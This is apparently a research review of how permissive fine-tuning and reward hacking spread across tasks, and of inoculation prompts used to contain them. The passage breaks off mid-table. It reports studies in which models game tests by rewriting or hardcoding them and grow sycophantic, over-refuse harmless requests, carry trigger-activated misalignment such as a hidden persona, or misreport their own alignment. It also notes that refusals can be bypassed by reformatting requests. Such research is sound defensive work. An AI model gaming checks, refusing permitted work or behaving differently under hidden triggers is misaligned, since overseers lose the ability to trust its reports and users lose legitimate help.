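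*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that the type of data matters. Training on incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment, while training on an evil character trait produced a strong and consistent effect, even on harmless prompts. The training was meant to give the model a malicious character, not to improve its fiction, so the experiment tested behaviour that nobody had permitted. It is still a reason to be careful with training data about villains that has lost its fictional setting, for example because someone removed the scene descriptions to save space.

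Researchers disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training, which would make emergent misalignment a form of forgetting. But Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a Qwen model that had only been pretrained and had no safety training to lose. Erosion may add to the effect in chat models but cannot be the whole cause.

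*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers an explanation that fits this better. A model can learn to give harmful replies in one domain only, but general harmfulness is a more stable and efficient way to fit the same data. Experts surveyed before the result was known failed to predict it, so an engineer shouldn't rely on intuition about which datasets are safe.

Adapter size may influence which solution the model learns. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) repeated the experiment with LoRA adapters of ranks from 2 to 512. The rank limits how complicated a change the adapter can make. Misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks of around 50, so two teams could get different results from the same data if they chose adapters of different ranks.

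In most of these experiments, the training set contained only harmful examples. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument that such narrow data doesn't realistically represent full training, and that experimenters should mix in benign data. A developer who adds a small villain dataset to a large general one may therefore see much less spread.

### Shortcuts that move between tasks

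Reward hacking is another behaviour that nobody permitted, although training rewards it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that learns one kind of hack takes up others. They trained a "Hacker" model to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding a detector. In programming, it could game the tests by writing the expected outputs into the code. In conversation, it could be sycophantic, agreeing with users even when they are wrong.

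In Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, training on code gaming raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, though nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the sycophancy task itself raised sycophancy to 71.8%. Training on code gaming therefore produced more than half the increase that direct training did, which is a lot for such different tasks.

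However, the comparison is with the model before reinforcement learning, so some of the rise in sycophancy might come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from code gaming. Comparing it with a model given the same amount of training on honestly solved programming problems would settle this. The Hacker was also under pressure to find exploits and hide them, so the figures may overstate the effect on a model that finds a loophole by accident.

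Protection against hacking carried over too, but less well. When Beigi and colleagues used a detector trained on sycophancy to reduce the reward for suspicious replies, code gaming fell from 61.3% to 48.2%, compared with 19.6% when the detector was trained on code gaming.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a simpler environment in which they could identify every hack exactly. The model has to use arithmetic on a given set of numbers to reach a target. It can edit both the file for its solution and the file containing the test that checks it. It can therefore earn the reward by solving the problem, by changing the numbers or the target, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. The researchers can tell which of these happened because they check the answer against the original problem.

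Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned models on 15,599 example solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which passed the test. About 1.2% of them, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The researchers then trained the models on 4,000 new problems with reinforcement learning. Only two of eight models learned to cheat without the examples, but several more did with them, and Qwen2.5-7B ended up cheating on over 96% of problems. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate stayed near zero, and it solved about 78% of the problems honestly.

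The models then cheated on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. They were shown some of the tests for each problem and wrote the expected answers into their code, whereas in the number game they had learned to rewrite the tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for a version specialised in programming. For Qwen3-8B, the share was 3% after fine-tuning on the examples and 17% after reinforcement learning. Rates were lower on a harder set of LeetCode problems.

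Counting only solutions that pass can exaggerate an increase in cheating. Suppose a model passes 80 problems honestly and 3 by cheating, so 3.6% of its passing solutions are cheats. If training makes it worse at programming and it passes only 40 honestly, that share doubles to 7% even though it cheats no more than before. But honest solutions would have to fall from 80 to 5 for the share to reach 38% this way, so the models almost certainly did cheat more.

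Khalifa and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a penalty for cheating in the number game. With the largest increase in the penalty, cheating on HumanEval fell from 38% to 15%. Both versions were trained on the same kind of problem, so comparing them gives better evidence than a comparison with the untrained model. The drop suggests that at least 23 percentage points of the cheating on HumanEval came from rewarded cheating in the number game. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains such results by supposing that the model learns a general strategy of satisfying the evaluator instead of doing the task.

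### Applying the figures to another model

For a developer with villain data, the most relevant figures are the drops of 7 to 22 points in average refusal rates, and the much larger drop for Krueger. They come from models with no more than 9 billion parameters, and size alone isn't enough to predict what would happen in a larger one. Emergent misalignment was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o, and the smallest models in the number game were mostly less prone to cheating. But Llama3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even though it was given the same cheating examples as Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size, so a developer would have to test their own model.

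Automated judges add some uncertainty. GPT-4o judged the refusals of the role-play models and the answers of the insecure-code models, and GPT-4 classified the code gaming. Khalifa and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found moderate to substantial agreement, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Villain training changes the style of replies, and style can affect the judge's verdict. The judge may therefore make errors at different rates before and after training, so the errors may not largely cancel out when the two sets of replies are compared. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, an experiment posted on an online forum, found that models gave lower scores to replies with swearing even when told to judge only the content. A judge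 might likewise count a villain-trained model's rude refusal as harmful. Developers can check for this by having people read a sample of replies from each model.

Asking a fine-tuned model whether it is misaligned is not a reliable way to find out. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six harmful domains. Some of the models described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned.

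### A large change that hardly spread

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b by rewarding harmful answers to requests rewritten as maths problems and penalising harmful answers to the same requests in plain words. Nobody would permit such answers in a real product, but the maths format stands in for a permissive task and the plain format for a strict one. This makes the design closer to joint training on two tasks than the insecure-code experiment is.

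The rate of harmful answers to new requests in the maths format rose from 8% to 82% within 60 training steps. For plain requests, the rate started at zero and barely changed. It also barely changed for requests turned into a story scene or preceded by "Hypothetically", but rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code. The training may still have had wider effects, since lying on a separate honesty test increased more in this model than in versions that had first learned a set of written principles.

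Those principles did little to stop the harmful answers themselves. The models that had learned them gave harmful answers to 60% of the maths requests after 60 steps, and by 120 steps their rate had risen to roughly the original model's.

Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded the model for cheating in programming environments. Cheating rose from 3% to 38% on new problems with tests that contradicted the task, but only slightly on larger software tasks and on short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule. Unlike the training on harmful requests, this experiment did not depend on a special prompt format, yet most of the increase still appeared on tasks similar to the training ones.

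In the maths experiment, the penalties on plain requests probably helped limit the spread, because the model practised refusing the same requests that it answered in the other format. Villain datasets usually lack such pairs. Researchers could measure how much the penalties contributed by repeating the training without them and counting the harmful answers to plain requests.

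## When permission stays local and when it spreads

A model trained to answer prompts that it used to refuse can learn either "answer this kind of prompt" or simply "refuse less". Both rules produce the same replies on the training data, but only the second loosens the model's behaviour on a strict task. Which rule it learns seems to depend largely on whether a simple feature of the prompts, such as a fixed phrase or format, is enough to account for the change.

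To see why, suppose a toy language model refuses a request when the score h + b + wx is above zero. Here h measures how dangerous the request looks, b is the model's general tendency to refuse, x is the strength of a feature that all the permissive prompts share, and w is the weight the model gives to that feature. Both b and w start at zero, and training has to lower the score of the permissive prompts by 10. Gradient descent changes b and w in proportion to their influence on the score. If x = 3, w therefore changes three times as much as b, and training ends at b = −1 and w = −3. The score of a permissive prompt falls by 1 + 3 × 3 = 10, while the score of a strict prompt, which lacks the feature, falls by only 1. If the permissive prompts share no such feature, b has to fall by 10, which lowers the score of every strict prompt by 10 as well.

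How far permission spreads also depends on the size of the change. If the model already rarely refused the permissive prompts, training might have to lower their score by only 2, and strict prompts would then lose at most 2 even without a shared feature. Permission should therefore spread widely only when training requires a large change and no simple feature can explain it.

Local learning also has a weakness, because anyone who adds the feature to a forbidden request gets the full reduction in refusals. For example, a user could get around the refusals of the model trained on harmful maths problems by rewriting a request as a maths problem.

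### Moving the trigger words

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, tested both conditions on Llama-3.1-8B. All the training requests and answers were harmless, but the requests contained alarming words that made the model refuse many of them at first. These words appeared either in a fixed place or scattered through the request. After training, the researchers gave the model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench and counted a reply as compliance if it contained no refusal phrase. The table shows the share of training requests the model refused before training and the share of harmful requests it complied with afterwards.

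| Position of the words | One word | Two words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, at the start | 1.00 / 0.13 | 0.81 / 0.09 | 1.00 / 0.17 |
| Fixed, at the end | 0.72 / 0.09 | 0.64 / 0.06 | 0.94 / 0.05 |
| Scattered | 0.33 / 0.11 | 0.43 / 0.32 | 0.91 / 0.69 |

The most informative comparison is between the two lower cells for four words, where the words and answers were the same and the model initially refused almost the same share of requests (0.94 and 0.91). Afterwards, compliance with harmful requests was 0.05 when the words had a fixed place and 0.69 when they were scattered. A single scattered word had little effect, as the toy model predicts, because the model had initially refused only a third of those requests.

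Each cell comes from a single training run. With 520 test requests, sampling error is no more than about 4 percentage points, but the variation between training runs is unknown. A gap of 64 points is unlikely to disappear in a second run, but the difference between 0.09 and 0.13 may be due to chance.

The experiment also doesn't rule out a third rule, broader than "answer this kind of prompt" but narrower than "refuse less". A model that sees alarming words in unpredictable places might learn to ignore them wherever they occur. AdvBench requests are full of such words, so this rule would also raise compliance.

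A single word can strongly influence whether a model refuses. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one unrelated alarming word to the end of 130 prompts that eight models had all answered. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In the model they studied most closely, refusals rose even with words that the model could identify as out of place when asked in a separate chat.

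Wang and colleagues also trained models on harmless requests that had no inserted words and no obvious fixed cue. Llama-3.1-8B initially refused about a third of these requests. After training, 94% of its replies to AdvBench contained no refusal phrase. A rule about inserted words is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, though some of the new requests still sounded alarming. The model refused 3.5% of ordinary requests, compared with 3.0% before training, so it hadn't become broadly erratic.

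A reply without a refusal phrase isn't necessarily harmful. An AI judge scored this model's replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), and the average was 2.82. The score was 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The figure of 0.69 for scattered words probably overstates the harm in the same way.

To isolate the size of the change, Wang and colleagues built four training sets with identical answers but requests that the model refused at different rates. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets, and after training its harm scores were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. These results fit the explanation well, although they again come from a single seed.

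One important control failed. If the change from refusing to answering is what damages the model's safety, training it to refuse the same harmless requests should leave its safety intact. Wang and colleagues tried this in two ways, but one model then refused everything and the other refused two thirds of ordinary requests, so neither result could show whether the direction of the change matters.

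### When the boundary is a topic

Developers more often define permission by topic than by the position of words. For example, a company might let a model answer questions about computer security but keep its other rules. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether such permission spreads by training two models to stop refusing in one topic and then measuring refusals in others. The training only made the models' own refusals less probable and included no harmful answers. The table gives refusal rates, rounded to the nearest per cent.

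| Topic of the request | Mistral: before | Mistral: security permitted | Mistral: safety permitted | Qwen: before | Qwen: security permitted | Qwen: safety permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
| General safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 | 100 | 95 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 71 |

Permission for computer security stayed fairly local. In Mistral, it reduced safety refusals by 30 points but hardly affected bias or toxicity, so general forgetting is a poor explanation for the drop. Permission for general safety spread much further. It reduced Mistral's refusals about computer security by 57 points, about as much as it reduced refusals about safety, the topic Mushtaq and colleagues had targeted. The two topics are harder to compare in Qwen, because they trained all its weights for safety but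 only an adapter for computer security.

A topic like "general safety" has a vague boundary. A request to break into a hospital's computers belongs to both safety and computer security, and no single phrase marks the difference. Before training, Mushtaq and colleagues measured how similar the topics were inside Mistral. Computer security was most similar to safety, while safety overlapped with every other topic. Permission spread in the same pattern. This match is suggestive, but it rests on only two permitted topics.

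Adding refusals from the other topics to the training data repaired much of the damage, but how much depended on the training method. In Mistral, refusals about computer security rose from 10% to 70%, slightly above their original level, but refusals about bias rose only from 40% to 57%. When Mushtaq and colleagues instead trained Mistral on answers to the safety prompts and added the same kinds of refusals, refusals about bias returned to 96%.

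### Drawing the boundary in joint training

These experiments suggest that permissive behaviour is more likely to stay within one task when the boundary with stricter tasks is clear and consistent, and more likely to spread when it is vague. A boundary is clear if some simple feature appears in every permissive example and in no strict one. The format in the maths experiment was such a feature. Fiction has a less clear boundary, since villain dialogue may come with a detailed scene or no setting. Developers can also add a distinguishing feature on purpose, as they do with inoculation prompts.

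If the toy model is also trained on strict examples whose scores must stay unchanged, b has to stay at zero and w has to account for the entire reduction. This works only if the strict examples lack the feature. If half of them contain it, the model has to find another difference between the two sets of examples to satisfy both. If it finds none, it may compromise, becoming too permissive on some prompts and too cautious on others.

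Applying this to joint training is still an inference, because the grid of trigger words contains no strict task and no experiment here varies how clear the boundary is while a model learns both tasks. Acting on it is reasonable anyway, since adding a consistent marker takes little work. A developer can also run the original model on the permissive prompts before training and count how many it refuses. A low rate suggests that the model will need to change little in training, but a high rate is harder to interpret, since the initial refusal rate was almost uncorrelated with later compliance across the nine cells of the grid. Wang and colleagues do not know of a measure that would show in advance whether an arbitrary dataset contains a usable cue.

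Mixing in ordinary data is a less certain protection. In a smaller Llama model, Wang and colleagues found compliance of 0.94 when all 1,000 training examples were initially refused requests, and 0.15 when half of them were ordinary. But when they kept all 1,000 refused requests and added 1,000 ordinary examples, compliance was still 0.86 with dialogue summaries and 0.81 with maths problems. Ordinary data was again half of the mixture, but there were twice as many refused requests. Summaries and maths problems may also be too different from those requests to teach the model where the boundary lies.

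### Strictness spreads too

Training a model to refuse can cause the opposite error. The model may refuse to discuss crime in a novel or explain a medicine when it should, because another task forbids something similar. This makes the model worse at the permissive task and can tempt developers to loosen the rules everywhere, though it is not leakage of permissive behaviour.

In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to strengthen refusal in one category at a time by editing a small share of a model's weights. In Gemma-3-4B, an edit targeting crime raised refusals of health prompts from 10% to 60%, but that category had only about ten prompts, so the increase is roughly five refusals. The result for the whole test is more reliable because it covers 440 prompts in 44 categories, and there the same edit raised refusals from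 54.5% to 86.8%.

The benchmark treats all 440 prompts as unsafe, so many developers would welcome these extra refusals, but they would be a problem for a product that permits health advice. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0.4% to 2.8%, but those prompts included requests such as writing three adjectives about a day, which do not resemble requests about crime. Kasliwal and colleagues also chose the strength of the crime edit so that harmless refusals stayed below 10%. Their figures therefore show that strictness spread between risky topics, but not how it affects harmless requests that sound risky.

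Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, studied those harder cases and attributed excessive refusal to local cues. A harmful training prompt also contains harmless wording. If the model learns to refuse a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents, it may associate filing cabinets, documents or "explain the steps" with refusal. The researchers removed the harmful part from each training prompt and tested a Llama 3 model on what was left. The model refused 4% of these remainders before safety training and 71% afterwards. As the researchers rewrote the remainders to be less like the originals, the rate fell to 45%.

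Safety training normally includes harmless examples to keep refusals from spreading to harmless requests, but the choice of examples matters more than their number. A model trained with about 22,000 general instructions in the mix refused 95.75% of school maths problems, while one trained with 248 harmless requests made from the refused prompts refused 0.99%. The second model was slightly easier to misuse, answering 8% of the harmful requests in one test instead of 1%. It still refused 59% of a set of harmless requests chosen to look dangerous.

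The wording of refusals also contributes. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the replies in safety training into a statement of refusal and an explanation of the reason. It reports that the stock statement is a significant cause of false refusals, and that formulaic openings, even ones that contain no explicit refusal, can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the gradients of toxic prompts with those of harmless prompts that merely sound toxic, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In their account, training on one prompt changes the probability of refusing another roughly in proportion to the similarity of their gradients, much as the first-order formula predicts interference between driving tasks. The two kinds of prompt had highly similar gradients throughout training. As refusals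 of toxic prompts rose above 90% in two of three models, refusals of the harmless ones rose above 20%.

Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed this similarity, so more of it would not have taught the models the difference. Lu and colleagues therefore added an earlier training stage that makes the model's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt less similar. They report fewer false refusals with safety preserved, although one of their five tests for false refusals uses the same 250 prompts as the added stage.

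### Narrow safety training and poor villains

Strictness learned for one kind of harm can usefully spread to others. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a version of Mistral-7B that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. More than 90% of its replies to harmful requests were unsafe. The researchers fine-tuned copies on 500 helpful examples and 500 safety examples from one category, either harassment or illegal acts, after removing examples that overlapped with a category reserved for testing. Even the worst of these models gave harmful replies about 56 percentage points less often on a general safety test, and all of them improved on the reserved categories.

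This could be because the models learned to refuse more of everything, the opposite of "refuse less". The main results do not measure false refusals, so they cannot rule that out. But the training also affected the models' ethical views. The safety examples followed one of four written sets of principles, such as consequentialism or duty-based ethics, and Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. Models trained on a single category mostly favoured the views behind their own examples, though the results were weaker for principles of deference to humans. A general increase in refusals would not produce that pattern. The researchers think the training selects a character that the model had already learned to imitate from its original training text.

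Strictness learned in safety training may also affect how a model plays characters. *Too Good to be Bad* tested how faithfully finished models played 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, who are selfish but not necessarily malicious. A safety policy would have little reason to forbid most of what egoists say, so if safety training causes this drop, its effect extends well beyond forbidden content.

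Some of the failures look like misplaced strictness. In one scene, a Claude model turned a contest between two manipulative rulers into an exchange of insults and threats, perhaps because its training discouraged deceit more than plain aggression. However, the benchmark compares finished models, so it doesn't show that safety training caused the weakness. Testing that would require comparing copies of one model before and after safety training. Villains also make up only 2.6% of portrayals in the source material, and may be harder to play for other reasons. The penalties for individual traits don't always follow the overall trend, either, since models lost slightly more points on loyal paragons than on cruel villains.

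### What refusals share inside a model

A shared internal mechanism for refusal would explain why permission and strictness both spread. Researchers look for one by recording a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. They average the activations for prompts the model refuses and subtract the average for prompts it answers. Adding the resulting direction to the activations makes the model refuse more.

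In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated such directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals involving hate speech, crime and questions that lack necessary information. The cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening any of the directions had a similar effect, raising both correct and false refusals. The researchers infer that refusals have a shared core plus features specific to each kind. Both rates were close to their maximum at the reported strengths, which may have hidden some differences between the directions.

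The cosines are weaker evidence of a shared core than they seem, because all but one of the directions were computed by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts. If that average and the averages for two kinds of refusal were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine between the two refusal directions would be 0.5 regardless of what the two kinds had in common.

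*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.41 between correct and false refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, and the same caution applies to this result. The paper also reports that false refusals have a different direction in each task studied, such as translation and sentiment analysis, while refusals of harmful requests share one direction.

Removing a direction is a better test, because it shows what the model can no longer do. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals nearly disappeared across several kinds of harmful request, but the model still refused 30–50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. In Maskey and colleagues' work, removing one direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and affected false refusals less. Removing a separate direction for each task ended the false refusals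 and preserved more of the correct ones. Developers may therefore be able to make a model less strict in one task without making it permissive in all of them, though this result comes from a single model.

Kasliwal and colleagues looked for overlap in the weights instead. For each of five harm categories, they selected the 20% of eligible components in Llama-3.1-8B that most affected refusal. Any two selections shared about 73% of their components on average, compared with 20% expected by chance. But the search used the same stock refusal phrases for every category, so part of the overlap may come from the wording of refusals rather than the recognition of harm. In Gemma-3-4B, refusal evidently doesn't depend on one small set of weights, since editing the lowest-ranked components still raised refusals of crime prompts from 35% to 80%, compared with 91% for the top-ranked ones.

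The link between these findings and the two rules at the start of this section is still conjecture. Wang and colleagues compared weight changes from their harmless but damaging data with those from openly harmful data. Among the weights where the damaging data differed most from ordinary training, its changes had a cosine similarity of 0.13 with those from one harmful dataset, compared with 0.04 for ordinary training. For another harmful dataset, the figures were 0.23 and 0.20. These differences are small, and the researchers leave the mechanism unresolved. No one has shown that scattered trigger words weaken a shared refusal direction while words in a fixed place leave it unchanged.

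A model that has learned to refuse less might still represent harmful requests as harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS represents harmfulness and refusal almost separately, with a cosine of 0.16 between them. A monitor that reads the model's activations might therefore detect a dangerous request even when the model answers it, but it is unknown whether the harmfulness signal survives permissive fine-tuning.

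## Marking permitted behaviour during training

Developers can mark a permissive task's training examples to distinguish them clearly from those for stricter tasks. They attach a fixed instruction or a reserved token to every permissive example, leave it off the strict ones and train the model as usual. After training, they omit the marker wherever the strict rules apply. The best-studied marker is the inoculation prompt, an instruction that requests or permits the behaviour in the examples. For villain dialogue, it might be "You are playing a cruel character in a novel."

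Most research on inoculation prompts concerns behaviour that developers never want, such as writing insecure code, so developers stop using the prompt after training. A company that wants permissive behaviour in its fiction product would keep the prompt there and omit it everywhere else. It therefore needs to know how the model behaves with the prompt, without it, and with prompts that resemble it.

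### Why a marker should contain the behaviour

In the toy model of refusal, strict prompts lost 1 point instead of 10 when all the permissive prompts shared a feature. A marker provides such a feature. An inoculation prompt can also reduce the change that training has to make. If the instruction alone provides 8 of the 10 points, training has to provide only the other 2, and strict prompts lose 0.2 points.

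In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model also used Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", it answered later questions in English, though still often in capitals. The researchers think the method works mainly because the prompt makes the training examples less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general.

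Another of their experiments is closer to joint training on two tasks. Half of the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. The model later answered in Spanish about 60% of the time when it was trained without a marker, and never when the Spanish instruction was included with the Spanish half only.

Tan and colleagues also put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples in three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including the insecure code dataset. When tested without the prompt, the models rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions but still wrote insecure code. The researchers suggest that this happened because the prompt targeted broad malice and not the narrow habit of writing insecure code. If so, a developer training a model to write vulnerable code for security lessons needs a marker that describes vulnerable code.

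The meaning of the prompt matters a great deal. A nonsense token in the same position didn't prevent misalignment from the insecure code, and neither did a prompt that was worded like a successful one but didn't mention errors in the code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, developed the same method in parallel. They used four kinds of flawed training data: code that cheats on tests, restaurant ratings that depend on whether the review mentions ambiance, praise for users' maths answers, and rude replies from Reddit. In each case, a suitable prompt reduced the unwanted behaviour, and the model still learned most of what it was meant to. When they trained Qwen2-7B entirely on cheating solutions, it solved more problems correctly than before training with two of the four prompts, presumably because even cheating solutions teach correct Python.

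### Prompts that resemble the training data

Tan and colleagues noticed that models they had inoculated against malice could still give misaligned answers when the system prompt was "You write secure code". In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this problem systematically. They tested three common precautions: using inoculation prompts, mixing in benign data, and training on benign data afterwards. After each of these, models could look safe on ordinary questions and still give misaligned answers to questions that resembled the training data.

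The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for training without a fixed inoculation prompt. The figures for poisoned recipes cover three selected questions, and the others are averages over the eight standard questions about emergent misalignment.

| Training data | Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts resembling the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes, 20% of them poisoned fish dishes | GPT-4o | 0 | 1.4 to 8.7 |
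| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 22.3 |
| 20% insecure code, 80% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 31.2 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | GPT-4o | under 0.4 | 25.0 |
| 90% insecure code, 10% benign chat | GPT-4.1 | under 2.1 | 43.3 |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign chats | GPT-4o | near 0 | 0.41 |
| Insecure code that users requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near 0 | 7.1 |

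In the recipe experiment, every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. The researchers then asked questions in pairs, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" with and without "in the maritime industry". The maritime version produced misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The rate was 1.4% for a question about a seafood dinner party and 8.7% for a remark about being bored on a fishing trip. The ordinary versions produced no misaligned answers. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common falsehoods, was unchanged, so a developer who ran only the ordinary questions and TruthfulQA would have found nothing wrong. With 100 answers per question, the lowest rate comes from very few misaligned replies, but rates rose with the share of poisoned recipes, which supports the overall finding.

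The effect was much larger with insecure code, where the prompt that resembled the training data asked the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. Reducing insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data lowered GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under this prompt by less than 3 percentage points, and even models trained on 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers. On individual questions, the rate sometimes rose as the share of insecure code fell.

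Benign training afterwards worked far better, leaving only 0.41% of answers misaligned under the code-like prompt, though that is still about ten times the rate without the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues didn't match the amounts of data in the two experiments, so the order of training may not explain the difference. The later training may also weaken the permissive behaviour, which is a drawback if the developer wants to keep it.

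The insecure code that users requested for teaching comes closest to a real permissive task. Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on it. But when Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions inside a message about preparing class materials, GPT-4.1 trained on this code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, including sexist remarks about women's roles. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone doesn't explain the GPT-4.1 result.

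### When the marker itself becomes a trigger

Inoculation prompts had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts. Some innocent prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", produced substantial misalignment. The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

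An experiment with role-play is more worrying for anyone who trains a model on villains. The training data contained 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, all in a distinctive format, and about 3,000 ordinary examples. When asked for its name in that format, the trained model said it was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When asked without the prompt, seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time. With the prompt, the rate was close to 100%, far above the 31% for the model trained without it.

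Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often made the models adopt the Hitler persona again. "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 90% in some models and had no effect in others, although the models differed only in random seed. A company could easily write a prompt like that for a children's game. However, these tests also used the distinctive format, and the models behaved normally without it, so in practice the persona would appear only if the format and such a prompt occurred together.

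This is leakage, because training on the marked examples increases forbidden behaviour on strict tasks that resemble the permissive one. It is easy to miss in an average. Suppose 1% of strict requests resemble the marked data and the model answers 22.3% of those badly. The overall rate is then about 0.2%, and a test of 200 randomly chosen strict requests would produce no bad answers about 64% of the time.

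A marker can also switch on more than the developer permitted. Conditional misalignment, which appears only when a trigger is present, is as broad as the ordinary kind. When the trigger was present, models trained on nothing worse than insecure code gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views. A fiction model that writes villains only when the marker is present might therefore also give a novelist dangerous medical advice while the marker is on.

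### The model's own answers and reasoning

Dubiński and colleagues found two changes to the training data that reduced the problem. One was to use on-policy data, meaning answers written by the model being trained. They asked GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies, then trained it on these lies with the same prompt. They discarded every answer that contained a word starting with "a" so that the model had something to learn. When given the prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to general questions 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on lies written by another model, Qwen3-32B.

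After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own lies, prompts that were similar to the marker or had the opposite meaning no longer triggered any misalignment. This matters more for strict tasks than the drop from 21.6% to 11.6%, because strict prompts are far more likely to resemble the marker than to repeat it exactly. But in a version of the experiment with a longer prompt, on-policy data helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably and Qwen3-32B hardly at all.

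The other change was to include written reasoning in the training examples, such as a note that the user wants a wrong answer. With the exact prompt present, DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. When the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers that followed it, the rate still fell to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself accounts for only about 3 of the 15 points.

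These results may partly explain why inoculation prompts have worked well at Anthropic. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the company reported that the prompts reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, and it has started using them to train Claude. In reinforcement learning, a model typically learns from its own answers, and Anthropic's models also wrote out their reasoning. But the company's tests left out the inoculation prompt, so they don't show how the models behave when a prompt resembles it.

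### Reserved tokens

An inoculation prompt in plain English shares words with many prompts that users write. A reserved token might avoid this because it never appears in ordinary text. But a new token means nothing to the model, so it cannot explain the behaviour in the training examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tried to give such a token a meaning before fine-tuning. They trained a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model on synthetic documents in which the token denotes a "quarantine" mode. The AI systems in these documents behave badly in that mode and normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with the token in the system prompt.

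Without the token, the model then gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning without the special documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the figures were 17% and 41%. O'Brien and colleagues then told the model in ordinary words that it was in some special mode, without using the token.

| Mode named in the system prompt | Risky advice, % | Broader misalignment, % |
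|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 17 |
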